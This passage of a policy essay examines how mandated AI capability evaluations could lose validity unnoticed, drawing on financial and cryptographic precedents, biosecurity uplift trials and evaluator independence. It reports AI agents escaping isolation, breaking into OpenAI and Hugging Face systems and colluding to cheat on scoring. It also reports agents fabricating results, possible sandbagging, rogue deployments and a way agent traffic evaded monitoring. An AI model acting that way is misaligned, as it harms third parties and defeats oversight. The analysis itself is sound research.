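2. an outcome that people can observe
3. enough cases to tell a bad method from bad luck
4. a way to attribute the outcome to the method's error and not to some other cause

### Feedback in the older cases

Value-at-risk comes closest to meeting all four, because backtesting gives a supervisor about 250 pairs of predictions and outcomes a year. The 29 exceptions at UBS in 2007 were far too many to attribute to chance. But backtesting provided little data on the extreme losses that mattered most.

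A PCI DSS certificate implies that a firm is less likely to be breached, but not by how much. Forensic investigators could often establish how thieves got in, but they judged each firm knowing that its defences had failed. Nobody had reliable breach rates for compliant and non-compliant firms, and without them even a long list of breaches can't show whether compliance helps.

When researchers find a flaw in a validated cryptographic module, they can usually demonstrate it on a real device, which leaves little doubt that the module is at fault. But nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. Infineon's chips went through about 80 evaluations in 14 years before anyone noticed the flaw in them.

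Mathematicians showed that the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG could have built in a trapdoor, and leaked documents suggested that they had. This evidence discredited the method, and losses played no part. Someone using the trapdoor would have left no trace, as Juniper had to tell its customers.

| Method | Prediction | Outcome | Number of cases | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | Exact, every trading day | Daily profit or loss | About 250 a year for each bank | Fairly good for one-day losses |
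| PCI DSS | Vague: compliant firms are safer | Breaches, if someone notices | Many breaches, poor denominators | Forensic reports, written with hindsight |
| FIPS 140 | Narrow: the module meets the standard | Flaws found later | Hundreds of certificates | Good, because others can reproduce a flaw |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Nobody can predict the output | Invisible | None | None |
| Finding that an AI model can't help with an attack | Often vague | Rare or hidden | Almost none | Very difficult |

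### When evaluators conclude that a model can't help

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators conclude that a model can't, for example, give an untrained person serious help with a biological weapon. The evaluators list the ways a model could contribute to harm, design safer proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and treat its failure as evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability.

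This reasoning depends on three assumptions. The evaluators must have thought of every important route to harm. Success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the real one; otherwise a model could fail the proxy and still help with the real task. The evaluators must have brought out everything the model can do. If an attack did follow, the developer could say its finding covered only the routes it had tested. "Serious help" has no agreed threshold either. A prediction that could be proved wrong would be more like "no more than 10% of beginners with this model will complete these tasks in eight weeks".

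The outcome is even harder to observe. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and no AI-enabled one had happened when Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* appeared. There would probably have been none even if some evaluations had been badly wrong, because few people want to carry out such an attack and fewer have the means. Someone who tries and fails has good reason to keep quiet. If they run a freely available model on their own computer, the developer won't have a record of the conversation.

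Safeguards also change the outcome. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the danger may never have been real. By contrast, a bank's losses on a given day show whether its VaR was too low, even if its supervisor has already required it to hold more capital.

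After a real attack, investigators would have to work out whether the attacker could have succeeded with a search engine, a textbook or a different model instead. Evidence about one model may also arrive when most people are using its successor. METR (2026) noted that companies launched four leading models during one eight-week laboratory trial.

Hacking attacks are common, victims notice many of them, and AI companies can sometimes match an attack with a user's conversations. Loss data could therefore reveal a mistaken finding about ordinary hacking much sooner than one about biological weapons, though attribution would still be difficult.

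### How many quiet years would be enough?

If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The approximation works well when n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this statistical rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

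This "rule of three" follows from the chance of seeing no events. A model-year is one model in use for one year, and p is the probability that the model contributes to a catastrophe in that year.

1. The chance that n independent model-years pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n.
2. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
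4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

To exclude a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000, evaluators would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. With 30 models in use at a time, that would take a century. Two years without a catastrophe across 50 models would exclude only a yearly risk above 3%.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because model-years aren't independent. Developers train models on much of the same data and protect them with similar safeguards, so a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others. The same small group of potential attackers also has access to most models. Suppose 300 models are in use for ten years, and the main uncertainty each year is whether any capable person attempts an attack. The record is then closer to ten trials than 3,000, and the exact upper limit for ten trials is about 26%.

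The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but new models keep becoming more capable. Thousands of model-years without an incident from older systems provide little evidence about a system that can do things the older ones couldn't.

Forecasts show that a decade without a catastrophic outbreak would tell us little about whether AI had raised the risk of one. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, some with strong forecasting records and others with expertise in biosecurity or virology. They asked how likely people were to cause, accidentally or deliberately, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when respondents were asked to assume that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed at the relevant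 laboratory work.

If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an outbreak is 0.997^10, or about 97%. If it is 0.7%, the chance is about 93%. Ten years without one would therefore hardly help a regulator decide which figure was right, even though the second is more than twice the first.

### A laboratory trial as a check on benchmarks

Researchers can produce outcomes in a laboratory instead of waiting for them to occur in the world. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

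The participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

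Benchmarks had suggested that AI would be much more useful. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also tested beginners with AI, but on a screen instead of in a laboratory. These beginners were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Only ten people answered the written questions, so it is hard to know whether the effect would be as large for other people.

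These results can all be correct. A virologist who asks a model about a failed experiment knows what to ask and can often recognise a bad answer, while a beginner may not. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately hindered users or more than doubled their success rate. AI users also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 stages.

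This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the average beginner several times as successful. It is weaker evidence about someone determined to cause harm, who might spend months learning to use the models well. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk".

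As a check on benchmarks, the trial met three of the four requirements: forecasters had recorded predictions, assessors could measure the outcomes, and random assignment dealt with most of the attribution problem. It had too few cases to meet the fourth. It also showed that expert judgement is a poor replacement for measurement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to finish, and the median virologist expected 40%.

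Trials like this are slow but affordable for large developers. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running new trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. The proposal assumes that a developer can undo a bad release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that assessors of AI systems in general consider whether anyone could detect an error and reverse its consequences.

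### Checking whether proxies predict the real task

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more systematic check. Researchers would choose many pairs of tasks, each consisting of an easy proxy and the harder target it stands for. They would measure how much AI helps people with both tasks and calculate the correlation across the pairs. The paper recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25.

This is a low standard. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that one measure accounts for in a simple linear model, so a proxy that barely passed, at 0.25, would account for only about 6% of the variation in real help. Researchers also have to run the target task safely, which rules out making an actual weapon. They would have to assume that a relationship they found on safer tasks also held for the dangerous one.

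*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how evaluation results relate to real-world harm as an unsolved problem. Realistic tests are often slow and expensive, and some create security risks.

### Re-testing an earlier conclusion

The laboratory trial seemed to support a common argument that beginners lack "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Of the people with AI, 56 had apparently requested the right DNA for the cloning task, but only 12 of them (21%) produced the correct result, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

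Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people with AI used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Bad advice may therefore explain much of the apparent lack of skill.

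The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes. Better advice could raise success rates even if beginners' practical skills stayed the same. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) similarly warned biosecurity professionals against relying on laboratory inexperience for protection. Both analyses come from SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test and so has some stake in whether benchmark results matter.

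This weakens the case for applying the 2025 result to a newer model, as a developer might do when arguing that the new model is "similarly safe". It doesn't overturn the result itself, which was about 2025 models. There seems to be no published repeat of the trial with newer ones.

There also seems to be no public case in which re-testing the same model overturned a developer's formal conclusion that it lacked a dangerous capability. Such a reversal could easily happen, though. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied so much with the harness that a threshold set between its two results would have led to opposite conclusions on the same day.

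### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026 OpenAI's test of several models' hacking skills, run with some safeguards reduced, led to real damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the tests.

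The incident is strong evidence that these models could attack real systems. If evaluators had concluded beforehand that the models couldn't, the break-in would have proved them wrong. But there seems to be no public record of such a conclusion, so critics can't cite the incident as a clear example of a capability test that missed a danger.

The incident casts doubt on the scores from the affected tests. The agents looked for ways to trick the automated scoring system, so a high score might have measured cheating instead of hacking skill. The incident also exposed a gap in what capability tests cover. A test can show that a model can break into a company's systems without showing whether it will do so unasked.

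OpenAI had recorded much of the agents' activity, but it was still difficult to find out what had happened. OpenAI first reported that the attack was an attempt to steal the answers to a benchmark. The later investigation linked it to the agents' efforts to learn how to exploit the scoring system. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that nobody noticed the agents' wider activity for two months.

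OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, and they worked at its offices for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The Indian Express reported that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read it. They saw no specific case of Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Wijk said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations.

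A person who misuses AI to plan an attack would probably leave much less evidence. Investigators might have to combine records of conversations with models from several companies, and some of those records might no longer exist.

### Incident reporting

In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping from a test environment or making up results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. The researchers would need to run the models involved and study the models' training data.

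Some incident reporting is already mandatory. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a developer may not have to report a break-in that caused none of these. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face was still voluntary, and he wants Congress to make it mandatory.

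Mandatory reports would give regulators more outcomes to study, but would not meet the other three requirements. Nobody can calculate a rate from METR's 44 incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. To help judge evaluations, a report would also have to include what the developer's tests had implied about the behaviour before it happened. The AI Office could then compare predictions with incidents across many models, much as a bank supervisor counts exceptions. Including near misses would make this comparison more useful, because they are more common than disasters.

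### Could an invalid evaluation go unnoticed?

Missing loss data matters to a regulator if the following argument is right:

1. Regulators usually keep a required method until someone shows that it has stopped working.
2. Real losses are one of the main ways to show this.
3. Losses from catastrophic misuse of AI are too rare, too well hidden and too hard to attribute to serve this purpose.
4. Other checks, such as theory, adversarial testing and laboratory trials, will miss some evaluations that have lost validity.
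5. A required evaluation could therefore remain in force after losing validity without anyone knowing.

Such an evaluation wouldn't yet meet the definition of a frozen method, because nobody would have published evidence against it. It could still be more dangerous than a frozen method, because even a regulator willing to change the rule would have no reason to.

The first premise fits the older cases well. The EU Code partly avoids the problem by requiring many developers to update their Model Reports every six months, whether or not anyone has found a fault. But a developer that reruns the same tests may repeat the error. The third premise is well supported for biological weapons but much less so for everyday hacking.

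The obvious objection to the fourth premise is that researchers can find a method's flaws without anyone getting hurt. They discredited periodic password changes with an experiment on defunct accounts, and Shumow and Ferguson needed only mathematics to show that Dual_EC_DRBG could have a trapdoor. A single demonstration can also refute a claim that a model is incapable of something. On this view, AI evaluations may get better feedback than many older methods, because testers can run a model thousands of times and change one condition at a time.

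The objection is largely right about specific claims. If a developer says that its model can't complete a particular hacking exercise, a skilled tester can try to prove it wrong. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the tester may have used the wrong prompts or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Testing is also poor at exposing exaggerated warnings, because demonstrating that a model can do one dangerous step doesn't show how much the danger of an attack has risen.

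Outside critics also need access. Anyone could read the specification of Dual_EC_DRBG and check the mathematics, but few people outside an AI developer can test its leading model without safeguards. Publishing realistic weapons tests could also help attackers. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety claims, where this is safe, and have outside experts review the reasons for them. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to stop development. Publishing the assumptions would give critics a specific claim to challenge even when they couldn't rerun the test.

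Finding an error is also different from getting a regulator to act on it, as the years of delay over Dual_EC_DRBG and value-at-risk showed.

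## Which warning signs apply to mandated AI evaluations

The older cases suggest eight signs that a required method is failing or will be hard to replace. An outsider could in principle check for each one.

1. People explain failures by redefining compliance. The test is whether anyone called a firm non-compliant before it suffered harm. Defenders of PCI DSS relied on later verdicts when they argued that no compliant firm had ever had a breach.
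2. Firms choose and pay their own assessors, as vendors do with FIPS 140 laboratories. Contracts and laws show who selects the assessor and where the money comes from.
3. Official review takes longer than the product's life. To check, compare the date of the decision with the date the firm replaced the product. Some cryptographic modules waited about two years.
4. Fixing a flaw endangers the certificate. This is the case if a corrected product loses its official status until someone approves the change, as a patched cryptographic module does.
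5. Known criticism has no route into the standard. The test is whether an outsider can send evidence to someone who has to answer it. Researchers who found 148 problems in three US security standards struggled to find such a person.
6. Skilled staff move from research to documentation. Records of staff time before and after the requirement would show this. The State Department borrowed security staff to help accredit its systems.
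7. Officials or firms adjust a new method until it reproduces the old result, as the EU's multiplier for bank capital would do. To check, apply both methods to the same case and see whether someone moved the threshold to keep the answer the same.
8. No outcome could show that the method failed. The test is whether anyone said beforehand what would count as a failure. Someone exploiting Dual_EC_DRBG would have left no trace.

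For AI evaluations, two of these signs are present, one is absent and five are unknown. Some are unknown because nobody has published the figures, and others because the situation hasn't arisen yet.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

AI developers generally choose, and often pay, the outsiders who evaluate their models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings.

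METR is an exception because it accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its web page *Featured Research*, although companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they bill for model use. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

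But METR still needs the companies' cooperation, and a company can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how this affected its assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies couldn't veto the report, but until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR disclosed all this itself and stands by its conclusions.

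Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture raises a more familiar conflict of interest. According to Tom's Hardware, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, while Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. A shared investment of this size gives Accenture an interest in Anthropic's success, even though Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not also sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess. US law already bars financial auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit.

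The second sign is present, mainly because developers choose their evaluators. New laws address part of the problem. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to be financially independent of the developer, but the developer will still hire them. California's SB 813, as enacted in September 2026, creates an official designation for independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The law doesn't require developers to use one. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to be independent and qualified, but leaves developers to find them.

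Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies no longer choose their own evaluators. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose evaluators from qualified bidders. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or inadequate qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completed stages of work, whatever their findings. The proposal is partly based on the fees that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products. An AI fund would need new legislation and several new institutions.

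*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends measures that would be easier to introduce. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. A new "auditor of auditors" could revoke the accreditation of those who did poor work. This would help only if the power were used, and critics of security certification knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence for bad work. Several contributors to both proposals work for organisations that carry out or promote evaluations, so they could benefit from new demand for audits.

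Even a well-designed fund would have few evaluators to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found that evaluators often share social networks and ideas about AI risk with developers' staff. An evaluator with no financial conflict could still overlook the same dangers as the developer.

### What evaluators can see and publish

An independent evaluator with poor access may find very little. In a three-week trial at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR employee discovered that changing one setting made an AI agent's activity look like traffic that the company's monitoring didn't cover. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts this finding and recommends embedded assessments, in which evaluators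 work inside a company with access similar to that of its own safety staff.

Outside investigators had more limited access to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't directly access the relevant infrastructure data, but OpenAI agreed to extend their time on site from the planned two days to six when they needed to clarify questions and correct gaps in their early drafts.

In October 2026 six METR employees began working inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the company's three levels of access:

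| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR has the third level and can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and model design remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic restricts information about model design because evaluators may also work for other companies.

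SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is at the first level, although Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later. Independent publication would be especially useful here because so little loss data exists.

The terms were still changing that month. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

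Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far an auditor has relied on the company's own statements. They consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Such a scale could stop a brief review of company documents from being mistaken for a full investigation.

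Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company would then gain nothing by withholding information, as long as regulators didn't treat an inconclusive report as a pass.

### How evaluators spend their time

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from research and pre-deployment testing to embedded assessments, but they expect growing demand to expand the supply of evaluators over time.

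METR's reports show that its work changed, but not what other work the change displaced. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a new programme of regular company-wide risk assessments. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists the first of these alongside an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews of companies' risk reports, an open-source testing platform and several research notes. METR also hired researchers in this period, so its research may have grown even if it took up a smaller share of staff time, but neither report gives staff hours.

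Assessment can also be research. The employee who found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring was attacking a real system, not filling in a template. But the six METR employees now at Anthropic work under strict confidentiality, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work, according to Clubic. This may limit how much other researchers can learn from their findings.

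So it is unknown whether the sixth sign applies. Developers' own safety staff may also spend more time on documents, but there seem to be no public figures on this.

### Review times and repairs

Developers in the EU don't have to wait for the AI Office to approve a Model Report before releasing a model, so AI has no equivalent of the FIPS 140 queue. An official finding could still come too late to be useful. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, while *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses an older estimate of 110 days. A developer could therefore release three to six models between annual audits, although companies often keep older models in use.

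METR's risk report, one example of an independent review, came out on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended on 16 March. That delay is about as long as the shorter estimate of the gap between releases. The AI Office has not yet published a conclusion about any model's evaluations, so it is unknown whether its reviews will be fast enough.

Gomez and colleagues explain why auditors may need several timetables. Evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Access controls and monitoring systems change more slowly, and company governance changes more slowly still. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit finding should come with a list of its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. This would be stricter than an expiry date, which can leave a finding in force after a major change.

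The fourth sign, a penalty for fixing flaws, is absent. Neither the EU Code nor California's SB 53 would make a developer wait for approval before closing a gap like the one METR found. A developer may have to update its documents after a major change, but this doesn't breach the rules.

Future certificates could discourage companies from making safety fixes quickly. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 setting up a pilot programme in which companies that pass an independent review can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a new version of a model should need a new assessment. This makes sense for a more capable model, but if a company also lost its legal benefit after a small safety fix until someone retested the model, it would have a reason to delay the fix. Officials could avoid this by letting the company release the fix at once and testing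 it afterwards.

### Criticism, incidents and new tests

Critics of AI evaluations can publish their objections, and some developers invite them to. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research (METR, 2026). METR didn't think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, Anthropic's framing of the questions, and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately.

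Published criticism doesn't necessarily change an official assessment. Under the EU Code, new evidence can oblige a developer to update its Model Report. If the developer dismissed the evidence, it is less clear how an outside critic could make the developer or the AI Office respond. It is therefore unknown whether the fifth sign applies.

Kalkar and colleagues propose several ways to handle disputes. An arbitrator would decide what information a company had to provide, and a panel of other evaluators would examine disputed findings. An oversight body would check a sample of evaluations, including some that had drawn credible complaints. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 addresses outdated methods more directly, as it would let the state revoke the licence of an evaluator whose methods became obsolete. Someone would still have to decide when that had happened.

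It is also unknown whether officials will redefine compliance after a failure. No public case seems to exist in which a regulator accepted an evaluation and then declared it inadequate after the model caused harm. In November 2026 the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how their risk assessments had changed after recent incidents. A useful answer would identify what the earlier tests had missed. Officials would be repeating the payment card council's argument if they concluded only that the developers had never properly followed the Code.

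Evaluators can make this argument harder to use by stating the limits of a finding in advance. Kalkar and colleagues want them to record their questions, their methods and the system version before testing starts, then publish what they left out. A developer then couldn't narrow the claim later to exclude a failure. But if evaluators define the original claim too narrowly, almost any real incident will fall outside it.

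It is too early to know whether developers will adjust new tests to reproduce old results. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for models that score above 60% on a hacking test, and its latest model scores 55%. It then adopts a test that is harder to game, and the same model scores 80%. If the developer sets the new threshold at 85%, the model still needs no extra safeguards. That might be reasonable if the developer had evidence that models become dangerous only above 85% on the new test. Without such evidence, the developer has only reproduced the old result. SB 53 requires developers to publish changes to their safety frameworks and explain the reasons for them, which should help outsiders spot such adjustments.

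### Outcomes that could prove an evaluation wrong

The eighth sign applies to catastrophic misuse, especially involving biological weapons, because loss data is lacking. It is less of a problem for how AI agents behave inside companies.

METR's risk report made claims that later events could contradict. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But METR thought the agents couldn't hide a large one from an active company investigation or keep it running against a serious effort to shut it down. Two months after the report was published, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the wider activity around the attack had gone unnoticed for some time. The incident is broadly consistent with the first claim. It doesn't contradict the second, because OpenAI stopped the agents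 once it investigated.

METR's conclusions applied only to February and March, and METR expected agents to become more capable within months. A later incident might therefore reflect a change in the situation since then rather than an error by METR.

### What would change the verdicts

The AI Office has to review the Code within two years of its publication. The other dates below are estimates of when enough evidence should exist.

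| Sign | Verdict | Result that would change it | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefining compliance | Unknown | Present if the AI Office answers a serious incident only by rejecting an assessment it had not challenged; absent if it identifies what the tests missed and asks for better ones | End of 2027 |
| Firms choose and pay assessors | Present | Absent if a public body or independent fund selects and pays the evaluators for legally required audits | End of 2028, the first year of Illinois's audits |
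| Slow official review | Unknown | Absent if the AI Office publishes a conclusion about a model before its developer replaces it; present if the conclusion comes later or not at all | August 2027, a year after enforcement began |
| Fixes endanger certificates | Absent | Present if a company loses the legal benefit of an independent review because it released a safety fix | End of 2028 |
| No route for criticism | Unknown | Absent if the Code's review invites evidence against evaluation methods and answers it publicly; present if outsiders have no way to get an answer | July 2027 |
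| Staff leave research | Unknown | Present if evaluators' time records show that required reports displaced research; absent if research hours hold steady or grow | End of 2028 |
| New tests reproduce old results | Unknown | Present if a developer replaces a test and moves its threshold to keep the old conclusion, without evidence about danger; absent if it lets a less favourable result stand | End of 2027 |
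| No outcome could show failure | Present | Absent if developers publish measurable predictions about their most serious risks and a new laboratory trial tests them | End of 2027 |

A single favourable case wouldn't settle every verdict in the table. If one developer accepted an unfavourable result from a new test while another moved its threshold, each would need a separate verdict.

### Is the comparison fair?

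One objection is that the precedents were all chosen because something went wrong, so their warning signs may be just as common in successful regimes. Suppose half of all required methods eventually freeze, and 80% of those show a particular sign. If 70% of the healthy methods show it too, seeing the sign raises the chance of freezing only from 50% to 53% (0.8 ÷ 1.5). If only 20% of the healthy methods show it, the chance rises to 80%. The older cases give some idea of how often frozen methods show a sign, but almost none of how often healthy methods do.

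AES strengthens this objection. The cipher is still sound, but products that use it go through the FIPS 140 programme, where vendors choose and pay the laboratories, reviews have been slow, and patches can invalidate certificates. So three of the signs were present even though the method worked. Regimes outside the sample also vary widely. Charnock and colleagues point out that US meat plants can't slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present, that nuclear power plants have at least two resident inspectors, and that the largest banks have examiners permanently on site. These arrangements avoid some of the eight signs, but a fair comparison would also need to measure how well they prevent harm.

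The signs therefore can't give a probability that AI evaluations will become frozen, but they can identify weaknesses that evidence from the older cases links to specific failures. For example, a developer that can choose its evaluator can choose a lenient one, even if most regimes with that arrangement work well. To estimate how much each sign matters, researchers could take a random sample of required methods and, before learning how each one turned out, record which signs were present.

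Another objection is that AI rules are too flexible to have the same problem. The EU Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations instead of a named test, so a developer that keeps using an obsolete evaluation may be breaking the rule.

This is a good argument about current rules, but it may not apply to the institutions that reformers want to build. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to define approved testing methods, and would eventually require evaluators to use validated methods in order to hold official status. This could prevent careless testing, but an evaluator might risk its status by using a better method before the standards body had approved it. Kalkar and colleagues recognise that methods will need revision and retirement, but don't specify how often. Brundage and colleagues' approach carries less of this risk, because auditors would follow a standard process while choosing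 their own methods.

A related objection is that AI developers often write the methods themselves, know their models better than any standards committee, and can replace a bad test without waiting for a legislature. OpenAI stopped reporting one coding benchmark and retracted its recommendation of another within months, much faster than regulators abandoned password expiry or VaR.

Banks built their own VaR models, and JPMorgan halved one office's reported VaR by switching to a new one. A firm that controls the method can correct an error quickly, but it can also choose a more convenient answer. With AI, the greater danger may be that tests change too easily. Developers can also try to influence what a test has to prove. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack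 that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion of damage. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors set their own criteria instead of only checking against those the company chose.

The most practical objection is that an ageing evaluation may be much better than none. Despite its limits, early FIPS 140 testing caught many security flaws before products went on sale. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI already receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. If lawmakers repealed evaluation requirements because of these warning signs, developers might stop running tests that still caught some dangerous models.

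None of the eight signs supports repeal by itself, because most of them concern how a requirement operates. An old test is worse than no test if people take more risks because of a result that means little, as investors did with top-rated mortgage securities. Regulators could reduce this danger by keeping old tests to trigger extra safeguards but requiring a current test before a developer removes any safeguard.
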